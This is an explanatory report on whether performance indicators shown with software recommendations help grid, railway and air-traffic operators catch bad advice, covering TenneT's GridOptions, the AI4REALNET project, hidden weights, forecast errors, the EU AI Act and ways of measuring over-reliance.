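# Recommendations explained by performance indicators: do they help operators choose well or lead to over-reliance?

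## What are indicator-based recommendations, and who uses them?

An indicator-based recommendation is an action that software proposes to the operator of a technical system, along with numbers that score it, such as the load a power line would carry, the delay a train would pick up, or what the measure would cost. Some control rooms for electricity grids and railways have such software, and researchers are developing it for air traffic management. The numbers serve as the explanation. In principle, they let the operator see why an action is good and notice when it is not. But favorable numbers may only make a proposal easier to accept, in which case the operator would follow bad advice as readily as good advice.

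Take a grid operator who is looking, one afternoon, at the forecast for the next day. Strong wind will push a lot of power through one high-voltage line, and around eleven in the morning the line will carry 112% of its rated limit. The software proposes three remedies and puts them next to the option of doing nothing (the figures are fictitious):

| Option | Peak line loading | Extra cost | Switching actions |
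|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 112% | €0 | 0 |
| A. Reconfigure one substation | 98% | €0 | 3 |
| B. Reconfigure two substations | 91% | €0 | 8 |
| C. Pay power stations to shift their output | 86% | €70,000 | 0 |

This situation is common. In *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) describe how renewable energy has made congestion (flows above what the lines can take) more frequent for companies like TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and large parts of Germany. Each remedy has a drawback. Option A costs nothing but leaves two points of margin on a forecast that may be off by more than that. Option B leaves more room but requires eight switching actions that people in the control room and the substations have to coordinate. Option C does best on loading but costs money. The operator may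 also have information the software lacks, for instance that a maintenance crew is at work in one of the substations.

### Operators and reliance

An *operator* is a person who runs a technical system in real time and is responsible for the decisions, such as a grid operator, a train dispatcher, an air traffic controller or a chemical plant panel operator. An *indicator*, or KPI (key performance indicator), is a number that scores an option or a system on one objective, such as delay, cost or peak line loading. A *recommendation* is an action, or a short list of actions, that the software proposes and the operator may accept, change or refuse.

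*Reliance* describes whether the operator follows the advice. It differs from trust, which is an attitude. An operator can distrust a tool and still follow it because there is no time to work out an alternative. *Over-reliance* means following advice that is wrong, and *under-reliance* means refusing advice that is right. "Wrong" can mean that the action would fail, for example by leaving the line overloaded, or only that a clearly better option was available.

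*Appropriate reliance* means following right advice and refusing wrong advice, case by case. An operator who accepts every recommendation from a tool that is right nine times in ten will also be right nine times in ten, but will have shown no *discrimination*, the ability to tell right advice from wrong. *Automation bias* is the tendency to favour automated advice and neglect evidence against it. It is one cause of over-reliance. Another is bad data, which can lead even an operator who checks everything carefully to follow wrong advice.

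Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, drew up scenarios for three operator jobs in a workshop with grid companies, railways and the Portuguese air navigation service. Grid engineers can reconnect parts of the network, shift generation, limit consumption or use batteries. They mostly look for a remedy by hand and check it in a simulator, with little automated help. Train dispatchers change a train's speed, path or platform when something goes wrong, often within minutes, and in a dense network a local change can spread delay far beyond where it was made. Air traffic supervisors decide when to split a region of airspace into smaller sectors and when to merge them again. They balance safety against capacity, with flight time and fuel burn as further indicators, and currently decide without any integrated support tool.

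Railways already have more of this software. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) mentions the Swiss railways' Rail Control System, which monitors traffic and offers routing options, and an automatic dispatching assistant at German Railway.

How much checking an operator can do depends heavily on the clock. Mussi and colleagues use the notion of a *last time to decide*, which is the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. If a line will disconnect itself at 11:00 and a remedy takes 20 minutes, the operator must decide by 10:40. Koster and colleagues held two sessions in TenneT's control room in which senior and regional operators thought aloud, and found that decisions depended strongly on both the available time and the uncertainty of the forecast. The two pull in opposite directions.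 A day ahead there is time to question the 98% in the table, but the figure rests on a shaky forecast. Close to real time the figure is much firmer, and there is hardly a moment to question it. (These were real operators, but the sessions explored how they reason. They were not a test of what operators do with wrong advice.)

### Three kinds of number

An interface can put quite different kinds of number next to a recommendation, and it is easy to mix them up.

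The numbers in the table above are predicted outcomes. "Peak loading 98%" means that peak loading on the grid is predicted to be 98% if the operator chooses option A. If the operator does, the next day's measurements will show whether the prediction was correct.

A *confidence display* is a number or signal that shows how likely the advice is to be right, such as "85% confident". It describes the adviser's reliability, not the state of the grid. A single failure does not refute it, because advice that is right 85% of the time is still wrong 15% of the time. Checking whether the 85% is accurate requires many cases.

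Other indicators are values from inside the model. *Feature weights* show how much each input, such as the wind forecast, contributed to the output. *Action values* come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error in a simulator and receives numerical rewards for good results. An action value is the program's estimate of the total future reward from an action. A value of 41.7, for example, has no unit that a dispatcher would recognise and can't be checked against any meter in the control room.

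These categories can overlap. The chance that a line will overload, given a range of weather forecasts, is a probability, but it is also a predicted outcome because it describes the grid. Designers often build the reward in reinforcement learning from quantities such as loading and cost, so an action value can combine several indicators. Still, the distinction is clear enough in practice that engineers build the functions separately. Bessa's *AINETUS*, a February 2026 presentation of a software platform for control rooms, lists failure prediction, uncertainty modelling and an explainability dashboard as components separate from the programs that propose actions. Leyli-abadi and colleagues also cite a proposal to alert grid operators in advance when an AI agent's confidence in its own action is low.

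The question is whether seeing predicted outcomes helps operators choose well. Confidence displays and internal values serve as comparisons, partly because experimenters have studied them far more.

### From a list of options to a single answer

The same indicators can leave the operator a lot to decide or very little, depending on how the software uses them. Human-factors researchers usually describe this with a scale of levels of automation, and most recommendation software falls within a few adjacent levels. At the lowest of these, the computer lists options and the operator chooses. At the next, the computer sorts or shortens the list. At the highest, it names one best option, and the operator only accepts or refuses it. Above these levels, the computer acts by itself and a person supervises.

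GridOptions, a tool that TenneT uses to manage congestion expected within the next 24 hours, comes close to simply listing options. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe it as the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission company's control room. They argue that giving operators evidence for and against a range of options uses their expertise and reduces both over- and under-reliance, whereas other tools offer recommendations that operators can only accept or reject. Koster and colleagues make the same claim. The idea is sensible, but both papers present it as part of a description of the tool, not as an experimental result, and Jan Viebahn of TenneT, who helped develop GridOptions, is an author of both.

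Railways are trying several levels of automation at once. In one arrangement that Mussi and colleagues describe, the AI helps a dispatcher explore alternatives or checks the dispatcher's own idea. In another, the AI detects a problem, decides and acts, while a supervisor reviews its performance and adjusts settings such as delay thresholds. The system planned for airspace sectors would either recommend a plan or implement it automatically.

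The levels overlap a little in use. If the software sorts the four rows of the table by loading and colours the top one green, a tired operator may well treat the list as a single recommendation. The comparison therefore has to include the layout as well as the label "list of options".

### AI4REALNET

The research project AI4REALNET works on power grids, railways and air traffic together, and puts recommendations and indicators on the same screen. It runs from October 2023 to March 2027 with just under €4 million from the EU's Horizon Europe programme. Ricardo Bessa of the Portuguese institute INESC TEC coordinates it, and the partners include the grid companies TenneT and RTE. The researchers use the open-source simulators Grid2Op for power grids, Flatland for railways and BlueSky for air traffic.

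For the screen itself the project uses InteractiveAI, a platform that, according to IRT SystemX's *Revolutionizing the supervision and control of critical systems* (2025), grew out of a collaboration between that French research institute, RTE, the railway company SNCF, Dassault Aviation and Orange. In Bessa's presentation the interface has a live view of the network that the operator can zoom into, a history of events, notifications about risks, and suggestions from the AI that the operator can adopt. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's report for the year to September 2025 on the European Commission's research portal, describes a "hypervision tool" that supports operators through recommendations, visualisations and KPIs. (Hypervision is the industry's word for bringing a control room's scattered screens together in one environment organised around the operator's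 tasks.)

AI4REALNET also has an evaluation protocol with 62 KPIs and 12 scenarios. Its *Evaluation and test protocols* divides the evaluation between two validation campaigns. Software agents simulate cyberattacks and equipment failures to test the AI's robustness. CORDIS lists the human measures as trust, usability, collaboration, workload and user experience. Most of these are attitudes or impressions, and an operator can report high trust in a tool without ever having faced a wrong recommendation from it.

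AI4REALNET uses "KPI" both for a number on the operator's screen and for a number researchers use to grade the AI. The 62 KPIs are of the second kind, so operators do not see 62 figures for each option. The same report lists robustness, transparency, explainability and usability as examples of the KPIs in the hypervision tool, but these are qualities of an AI system and would not help anyone choose between two options. Koster and colleagues use the term in a sense much closer to the operator's work. In one of their designs, the software keeps monitoring a plan's KPIs after the operator has adopted it and notifies the operator when the plan becomes less effective.

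Results from tests with people are still scarce. The publications listed in CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* include a 2025 user-experience evaluation of a decision-support tool for grid congestion, but no findings from the validation campaigns. The April 2026 paper by Koster and colleagues involved operators, but because it is a design study, it has no figures on how often they accept right or wrong advice. The timetable may explain some of this. In February 2026, Bessa still listed the integration of the components at RTE as planned for April, with further software releases until March 2027.

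### What EU law asks for

The European Commission's *Article 14*, part of the EU's AI Act, deals with human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Providers must supply such a system in a way that enables overseers to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers to stay aware that they may come to follow the output automatically or too readily, which the article calls automation bias. This applies in particular to systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, a description that fits indicator-based recommendations well. The duty concerns awareness, and the article does not limit how often overseers may follow wrong advice or require providers to measure this.

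The high-risk rules do not bind control rooms yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force a few days earlier and moved the date for critical infrastructure to 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that systems already on the market by then fall under the rules only if someone substantially modifies them later, and that systems used by public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. Technical standards are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists one finished harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

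It is also uncertain which tools the rules will cover. The Act's list of critical infrastructure includes electricity but not railways or air traffic. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, another law firm's briefing, says that AI in rail and civil aviation may still count as high-risk through product legislation. But only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to AI covered by the main rail and aviation laws, and Article 14 is not one of them. Article 14 would therefore apply to a train dispatcher's tool only through sector rules, if at all.

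In the electricity sector, whether software counts as high-risk depends on whether it is a "safety component". The amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes systems that serve only non-safety purposes, such as user assistance or performance optimisation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A tool that recommends remedies for overloads could plausibly be classified either way, and the draft examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* don't settle the question. One example of a high-risk system detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution and grid stability. Another example warns the control centre of coming outages so that the operator can switch loads in time. The Commission considers this system not high-risk because it does not act by itself, so wrongly predicting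 an outage does not cause one. That reasoning works only if the operator checks a wrong warning before switching anything, and automation bias is a reason to doubt that this will always happen.

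## What can a table of indicators tell an operator?

Whether an operator can catch a wrong recommendation depends partly on how the software calculates the indicators shown with it. The software takes a forecast of the system's state, lists candidate actions, simulates each one, scores the results, and ranks or selects what to show. A mistake at any step carries through to the table, often with no visible sign of it.

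TenneT's GridOptions is a useful case because its developers have published how it works from start to finish. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version, which covers part of the Dutch 110 kV grid where land is cheap and demand to connect solar parks is high.

### From forecast to table

TenneT's operators check the next day's grid the evening before. GridOptions uses the same grid model they do and the same forecast of how much power will enter and leave the grid at each location throughout the day.

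The tool considers only reconfigurations of nine substations. Inside a substation, lines connect to metal bars called busbars, and a switch called a coupler joins the bars. Opening the coupler splits the substation electrically in two, which shifts power onto other routes. The tool allows at most three open couplers at a time. A *strategy* is a schedule that sets the configuration for every time step of the day.

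The tool then simulates every permitted configuration at each time step. It calculates the flow on each line, first with all equipment in service (N-0) and then after the failure of any single component (N-1). The N-1 figure is usually the deciding one, since a grid counts as secure only if it can survive any one failure. Because there are so many cases, the tool uses a simplified, linear calculation at this stage, the "DC approximation", which ignores losses and differences in voltage.

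It then scores the strategies on five objectives and tries to keep each as low as possible:

- the line loading with everything in service
- the line loading after a single failure
- the number of times the configuration changes during the day
- the number of open couplers
- the amount of switching needed to get from one configuration to the next

The first two indicators concern security, and the other three concern how complicated the plan is to carry out. The real tool has no euro column like the one in the fictitious table at the start, because switching has almost no direct cost and the actions don't include paying power stations to shift their output (*redispatch*).

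To find good schedules, GridOptions first keeps the configurations that avoid overloads for many hours in a row. It then draws many random sets of weights for the five objectives and, for each set, computes the schedules with the lowest weighted total. This produces too many schedules to read, many of them near-duplicates, so the tool groups them by the substations they use. From each group it takes the best schedule on each objective, the best on average, and a few that change configuration as little as possible. With four or five groups, about 20 to 30 schedules remain, and they differ in the substations they use as well as in their scores. If a crew is working in one substation, the operator therefore has a fair chance of finding a schedule that doesn't use that substation.

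Finally, the commercial simulator that TenneT already uses in daily operations recalculates these few strategies with the full "AC" equations, and the screen shows the resulting figures.

TenneT first deployed a simpler version because the full search took too long and a new set of strategies every evening would have overloaded the operators, who need to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before applying it. TenneT runs the search offline on historical days and gives the operators a fixed shortlist, which the developers revise with them, for example once a month. Only the final simulation and the display run each day. The operators know every strategy on the list, but the list will not include a remedy that suits only the next day's unusual weather.

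### What the operator sees

The screen opens with the default strategy, in which all couplers stay closed. For each time step, it shows the highest N-1 loading, the highest N-0 loading, the number of substations to change and the number of open couplers. Yellow and red cells mark figures above a warning threshold. The operator adds other strategies to compare, then opens a second table showing the loading of individual lines after each possible failure, and finally opens a drawing of the switches to move. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) recorded three operators working through these steps, in a test that never included poor advice.

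With hourly values, an operator can see how long an overload lasts. A single figure for peak loading could be the same for a plan that overloads a line for one hour and a plan that overloads it for eight, though an operator might well accept the first and refuse the second.

Other tools give the operator a ranked list. Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, built a prototype around an agent that they had originally trained to run a simulated grid by itself. When a line is about to exceed its limit, the agent searches through possible sequences of actions and, in under three seconds, shows the operator the top results in order, with their predicted effects. The operator can test a candidate in a simulation before confirming it. Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues (2022), in *Power Grid Congestion Management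 via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero*, explain that, when the agent acts alone, it takes the action after which the simulated grid keeps running longest. This rule is sensible, but an operator who cares most about the number of switching actions, for example, would order the candidates differently.

A ranked list saves time, which matters a lot when the deadline is minutes away. The drawback is that somebody has already decided how to weigh the indicators against each other.

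### Dominated options and hidden weights

Choosing between two options involves no trade-off when one *dominates* the other, meaning it is no worse on any indicator and better on at least one. Options that no other option dominates are *Pareto-optimal*, and together they form the *Pareto front*.

Here is an invented example with three strategies:

| Strategy | Peak loading | Switching actions | Cost |
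|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 2 | €40,000 |
| B | 88% | 5 | €10,000 |
| C | 95% | 5 | €45,000 |

A beats C on all three indicators, while B beats C on loading and cost and ties with it on switching. An operator who cares only about these indicators therefore has no reason to choose C, whatever their priorities. The choice between A and B depends on how much a switching action matters to the operator.

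To name one best option, software commonly adds the indicators up with weights. Suppose it uses

penalty = loading + *k* × switching actions + cost/€10,000

where the lowest penalty wins and *k* is the number of percentage points of loading that one switching action is worth. A then scores 92 + 2*k* + 4, or 96 + 2*k*. B scores 88 + 5*k* + 1, or 89 + 5*k*. B wins if 89 + 5*k* is less than 96 + 2*k*, which means *k* must be below 7/3. With *k* = 2, B wins by 99 to 100. With *k* = 3, A wins by 102 to 104.

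The indicators are the same in both cases. Only *k* has changed, and a table that puts a star next to the winner may not show *k*. The formula also treats €10,000 as equal to one percentage point of loading, a choice that is even easier to overlook. If cost did not count, B would win only if *k* were below 4/3.

With positive weights, a weighted sum never picks a dominated option, so C is safely out. But it can also pass over options that somebody would want. Add a strategy D with 91% loading, four switching actions and a cost of €30,000. Neither A nor B dominates it. Its penalty is 94 + 4*k*, so it beats A only if *k* is below 1 and beats B only if *k* is above 5. No value of *k* does both, and changing the weight on cost does not help either, because D is worse on every indicator than the average of A and B. Yet an operator with staff for four switching actions and a budget of €30,000 could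 use D and nothing else in the table. (GridOptions also searches with weighted sums, but it keeps several strategies for each set of weights, which gives an option like D a better chance.)

Weights of this kind are common in real tools. Elia Group, which owns grid companies in Belgium and Germany, has developed one that planners at two European grid companies are evaluating. *Transmission Topology Optimization Using Accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) defines the tool's score as total overload in megawatts, plus 200 for each line overloaded in normal operation, plus 50 for each line overloaded after a failure. Clearing one line overloaded after a failure therefore counts as much as removing 50 MW of overload elsewhere. The tool limits the rule's influence by comparing plans only with others that need similar amounts of switching, so that both simple and drastic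 remedies survive.

A test by Fuxjäger and colleagues on about 245 simulated days with congestion shows how far a weight can move the advice. Their agent has a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly it prefers switching to redispatch. Raising it from 0.25 to 0.5 cut redispatch from 96% to 20% of what a redispatch-only agent needed, and increased switching from 3% to 57% of a switching-only agent's level. At both settings, less than half a percent of the original congestion remained, so an operator looking only at congestion would have seen almost no difference between two very different ways of running the grid.

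A weight can also act much earlier, where even a careful reader of the table would not think to look. In *Towards Efficient Multi-Objective Optimisation for Real-World Power Grid Topology Control*, El Manyari, Fuxjäger and colleagues (2025) trained one agent with a reward that put 95% of the weight on line loading and 5% on leaving the configuration unchanged. A second program then looked for the best plan for each possible number of changes and discarded the dominated plans. This program could choose only from configurations that the agent proposed, so the 95-to-5 split influenced which plans reached the table, even though the table has no overall score and looks neutral.

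### What the table leaves out

Some objectives are missing because nobody measured them. The first version of GridOptions has no indicator for voltage or for dynamic stability (whether the grid settles down again after a disturbance), and its developers list both as future work. Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) report a loading figure from the simplified calculation in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*. They explain that a value below 100% means that no line exceeds its thermal limit in the failures considered, but does not guarantee that voltages, stability or protection equipment are in order. Elia's planners have to run additional studies of such matters themselves if they think them necessary.

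A table can show the same values for plans that an operator would want to tell apart, even on the objectives it covers. Groeneveld and colleagues, two of whom work at TenneT, computed the entire Pareto front for one badly congested day on part of the Dutch grid. It contained 163,807,652 plans but only 83 different combinations of indicator values. On average, nearly two million plans share each combination, although they may use different substations at different hours. This is a strong reason to select plans that differ in kind, as GridOptions does.

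Some constraints also lie outside the model. The first version of GridOptions marks switches that nobody can operate remotely, but it still proposes strategies that use them. Koster's master's thesis, *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (2025), which includes observations from two half-shifts in a TenneT control room, adds that splitting the grid to relieve congestion can cause grounding problems, and that operators have to coordinate even routine switching with people on site. Local knowledge can also show that an option is better than it looks. Operators sometimes accept N-1 loading of 100% to 120% for a while. They have more leeway with overhead lines, which cool better than underground cables, so a red cell may be acceptable on some lines but not on others.

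The third gap is that the table doesn't show uncertainty. A cell reading "88%" looks the same whether the forecast is accurate to within one percentage point or fifteen. In one of the Elia test cases, the best plan left 905 MW of overload and a simpler one left 918 MW. Westerbeck and colleagues point out that this 13 MW gap barely exceeds typical forecast errors, and they expect operators to choose the simpler plan. A table sorted by overload would still rank the more complex plan first. Leyli-abadi and colleagues list uncertainty quantification among the things GridOptions still needs.

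The hardest omission to notice is an option that the software never generated. Groeneveld and colleagues also ran an evolutionary algorithm, which improves a population of plans by mutation and recombination, on the same congested day. They tried various settings with 15 random starts and a limit of 30 minutes. No version found a plan that kept N-1 loading below 100%, although the exact method showed that such plans existed, some with only one change of configuration during the day. An operator who saw only the algorithm's results might have concluded that switching could not clear the overloads, and paid for redispatch. The comparison did not include GridOptions, which searches differently. Agents that learn from past data have a related weakness. El Manyari and colleagues' agents cleared the overloads on every test day from the period they had trained on, but only on somewhat more than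 75% of days from a later period.

Operators miss options too. The review *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) cites a study of the PJM grid in the United States in which computed switching solutions outperformed those based on operators' prior knowledge and offline studies. The best protection against missed options is probably to let both the software and the operators propose them. GridOptions currently does not let operators enter their own plan and see it scored next to the others.

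### When the recommendation and its indicators share an error

These gaps would matter less if the operator could rely on the numbers in the table. But the same forecast usually produces both the recommendation and the indicators that support it, so if the forecast is wrong, both are wrong.

Suppose the wind forecast for the next day is 300 MW too low. Under strategy B, every extra 20 MW of wind adds one percentage point to the loading of the critical line, so the line will reach 103%, not the 88% shown in the table. Under strategy A, the power spreads out more and it takes 60 MW to add a point, so the loading rises from 92% to 97% and stays within the limit. (These figures are also invented.) The software recommended B for its low loading, which came from the bad forecast. The operator cannot see this from the table. Running the simulation again will only return 88% again, and adding more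 indicators will not help if they come from the same forecast.

Something similar happened while Koster was in the control room. A senior operator noticed that the loading of one line had risen to 110%, but the forecast showed no congestion there. The loading then reached 120% and set off alarms. The operator devised two ways to reroute the power and tested both against the live state of the grid, but neither was good enough. GridOptions uses data from the same forecasting software, so a table made from that forecast would presumably have shown no congestion either. The operator was not given a recommendation, so the episode shows how the forecast can fail, but not how an operator would have treated advice based on it.

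Fuxjäger and colleagues tested, in simulation and without operators, how switching plans perform when the forecast is wrong. Their agent planned for one set of conditions, and they then changed the wind by 10% up or down everywhere, or raised it by 25% in one half of the grid and lowered it by 25% in the other. Over 75% of the actions still left the grid less congested than doing nothing would have. A small share did much worse than doing nothing, with what they call "potentially disastrous overflows". There were more of these failures than under the original forecast, and many were larger. The original predictions alone could not have shown which actions would fail if the wind changed.

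One remedy is to calculate with several forecasts. Bastianel, Van Hertem and colleagues (2025), in *Day-Ahead Transmission Grid Topology Optimization Considering Renewable Energy Sources' Uncertainty*, compared day-ahead forecasts for Belgian offshore wind farms with what the farms produced, and turned the differences into a handful of typical errors. In tests on two model grids, planning for at least six to eight such scenarios made total costs lower than, or about the same as, planning for a single forecast. The same scenarios could give the operator a range, such as "88%, but up to 103% in strong wind". That range would cover only the kinds of error used to build the scenarios, so it would not account for a power station tripping unexpectedly.

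A second calculation can catch only the errors it does not share with the first. Elia's tool runs the plans from its fast, simplified search through a full AC simulation before any planner sees them. In one test case, only 16.9% passed. About a quarter failed because the full simulation did not confirm the reduction in overload, or in the number of overloaded lines, that the simplified calculation had predicted. The check is very effective at catching approximation errors, but it cannot catch a wrong wind forecast because both simulations start from the same one.

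The various errors therefore call for different evidence:

| What is wrong | Do the indicators expose it? | What else would |
|---|---|---|
| The software recommends a dominated option | Yes, if the better option is in the table | A wider search |
| The weights do not match the operator's priorities | Yes, if each indicator appears separately | The weights themselves |
| The simplified calculation is off | No | A full simulation |
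| The forecast is off | No | Live measurements, a separate forecast |
| A constraint is missing from the model | No | Maintenance schedules, a call to the substation |
| A good option is missing | No | The operator's own plan, a wider search |

Indicators are really useful for the first two rows, and both depend on seeing alternatives. If the screen shows only strategy C, with its 95%, five switching actions and €45,000, the operator cannot tell that A and B exist. Those three numbers would make C look like a poor choice in a full table, but here they seem to justify it.

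Measurements from the following day can reveal forecast errors, and Viebahn and colleagues recommend using them to evaluate strategies because day-ahead data is "usually flawed". This may improve later advice, but it comes too late for the current decision. To catch errors before deciding, the operator has to look outside the table. The operators Koster observed regularly compared the forecast with live readings, weather radar, electricity prices and maintenance schedules when their workload allowed. During a congestion event, some of them at times watched only the bars that show line loading.

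## How is over-reliance measured?

An observer cannot tell whether an operator who follows a recommendation checked it or simply accepted it. To find out, researchers need to record what people do over many decisions, some of them with wrong advice. They developed most of their methods in experiments with online participants and everyday tasks, and few have tried them on people who run technical systems.

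### Before the advice or alongside it

Most experiments use the *judge-advisor design*, in which the participant decides alone, sees the advice, then decides again. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) explain in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that researchers need the first decision to tell whether a person who ends up agreeing with the software was persuaded by it or already had the same idea.

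The alternative is to show the task and the advice together. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 used two or more steps and four showed the advice with the task (some did both). In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) object to the two-step design because many real decisions do not begin with an independent judgment, and because people who have committed to an answer may cling to it. If they do, a two-step experiment will understate over-reliance in a control room where the alarm and the proposed remedy appear together. The two-step design fits better where operators work out a plan by hand before they consult the tool.

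### Four outcomes

Advice can be right or wrong, and the operator can follow or refuse it. Here is an invented record of 100 recommendations:

| | Followed | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Wrong advice | 14 | 6 | 20 |

The two basic rates are

over-reliance rate = wrong advice followed / all wrong advice = 14/20 = 70%

under-reliance rate = right advice refused / all right advice = 8/80 = 10%

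The over-reliance rate depends on what an author divides by. The same 14 mistakes are only 14% of all decisions, which sounds much less alarming than 70%. Raees and Papangelis list another version, which divides by the number of cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first.

Schemmer and colleagues use the first decision to define a pair of stricter measures:

relative AI reliance = cases where the person switched from a wrong answer to right advice / all cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right

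relative self-reliance = cases where the person kept a right answer against wrong advice / all cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

Both measures are ideally 100%, and both leave out cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. Suppose an operator already favours a plan that will overload a line, and the software recommends the same plan. The simple over-reliance rate counts this as over-reliance, while the stricter measures exclude it because the operator would have made the mistake anyway. A grid company would probably want to know both the simple rate and the stricter measures, since the line overloads whether or not the recommendation changed the operator's choice.

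In their experiment, 200 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was wrong on half of the 16 reviews each person saw. When participants saw only the AI's advice, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. When the screen also highlighted the words that had influenced the AI, the figures were 38.9% and 69.5%.

When participants disagreed with the AI, they switched to its advice about as often when it was right (29.6%) as when it was wrong (28.1%, or 100 minus 71.9). They mostly kept their first answer either way, so it is doubtful that the 71.9% shows people could recognise wrong advice fairly well, as Schemmer and colleagues read it. With highlighted words, the gap between the two rates grew to about eight points, so participants may have distinguished right from wrong advice a little, but the rise in relative AI reliance was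 only just significant.

Reporting only relative AI reliance or only relative self-reliance can also hide a trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations based on features alone, but lowered relative self-reliance.

### Sensitivity and response criterion

*Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study how people tell signal from noise, separates two things that the rates mix together. It assumes that each recommendation gives the operator an impression of how good it is. Right recommendations tend to make a better impression than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. *Sensitivity* is the distance between the groups, and corresponds to what this report calls discrimination. The *response criterion* is how good a recommendation has to look before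 the operator accepts it.

If *H* is the share of right advice that the operator follows and *F* the share of wrong advice, the usual formulas are

sensitivity *d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

criterion *c* = −½ × [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes roughly 1. The formulas assume that both groups of impressions follow bell curves of equal width. A sensitivity of zero means the operator follows right and wrong advice equally often. A negative criterion means the operator is generally inclined to accept advice.

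In the invented record, *H* is 90% and *F* is 70%, which gives a sensitivity of about 0.76 and a criterion of about −0.90. The operator has some ability to tell right advice from wrong, but accepts most of both. Accepting advice readily makes sense if the tool is nearly always right and its mistakes do little harm. But an interface that only makes operators more willing to accept advice does not help them recognise bad recommendations.

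### Why agreement and accuracy mislead

Many studies report how often people agree with the AI. In the invented record, the operator agrees 86% of the time, and this figure would be the same if all 14 recommendations the operator rejected had been correct.

Accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right, seems a safer measure, and 16 of the 22 experiments in the review use it. Schoeffer and colleagues show why it is not enough. Take a yes-or-no task in which the AI is right with probability *p*, and a person who follows a share *A* of the advice without any ability to tell right from wrong. The expected accuracy is

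accuracy = *A* × *p* + (1 − *A*) × (1 − *p*)

If the AI is right 70% of the time, a person who follows half of its advice will be right 50% of the time. Following 70% of the advice raises this to 58%, and following all of it to 70%. As long as the AI is right more than half the time, anything that makes people accept more advice will improve their accuracy, even if they learn nothing about which advice to refuse.

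They also compare two imaginary interfaces for this AI, both of which raise accuracy from 50% to 60%. With the first, people follow only 30% of the advice, rejecting every wrong recommendation but also many right ones. With the second, they follow 90%, including every wrong recommendation. Accuracy alone does not distinguish the two interfaces, but the difference would matter a great deal to operators in a control room who have to avoid dangerous actions.

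### A gain from accepting more

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 online participants to judge whether the asking price of a used car was reasonable or too high. All had experience of buying or evaluating used cars, but none were professional dealers or appraisers. Each participant saw 16 listings with photos, technical specifications and advice from an AI, which was right on 12 listings and wrong on four. Three car experts had decided the right answers.

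One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. The others also saw separate verdicts based on the photos and on the specifications, or a short written explanation, or both:

| Shown with the overall verdict | Right decisions | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 61.8% | 68% | 56% |
| Separate verdicts | 63.1% | 72% | 64% |
| Explanation | 63.9% | 72% | 60% |
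| Separate verdicts, each explained | 66.9% | 77% | 65% |

Mishra and colleagues define "appropriate reliance", the first column of figures, as a correct final decision, so in this task it is just accuracy. The rise from 61.8% to 66.9% therefore doesn't show that over-reliance fell. A person who accepted all the advice, including the wrong advice, would score 75%, well above all four groups.

The other columns show that, between the first group and the last, people followed right advice about ten points more often and wrong advice about eight points more often. Because three quarters of the advice was right, accepting more of both kinds produced the gain. In signal detection terms, sensitivity rose only slightly, from about 0.31 to 0.38, while the criterion fell from about −0.31 to −0.56. Mishra and colleagues also conclude that the fuller displays made people accept more advice, with no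 detectable improvement in telling right advice from wrong.

Showing people the separate verdicts had an effect when the two verdicts agreed. On those listings, people followed 80.0% of the right advice, up from 70.8% without the verdicts, but rejected only 25.0% of the wrong advice, down from 37.5%. Yet the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. People seem to have taken the agreement as confirmation, although both verdicts came from the same language model and could share its mistakes. Indicators calculated from the same wind forecast can also agree because they share its errors.

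The experiment can't show how many participants would have made the same mistakes without the AI, because they never decided alone. With four wrong recommendations per person, each group's over-reliance rate is based on 240 decisions, too few to tell whether a difference of a few percentage points is real.

This second problem would be much worse in a control room. If a tool is right 95% of the time and ten operators each work through 20 cases, they will see about ten wrong recommendations in total. Researchers can add more wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues did this with an AI that was 86% accurate, by picking reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. But people may behave differently with a tool that is often wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues cite work in which people relied too much on highly capable AI and too little on weaker AI.

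### Several options and no single right answer

In a yes-or-no task, a person who rejects wrong advice automatically gets the right answer. A grid operator who rejects a bad plan still has to find a better one, and may pick something worse. There may also be no single right answer, only options of varying quality.

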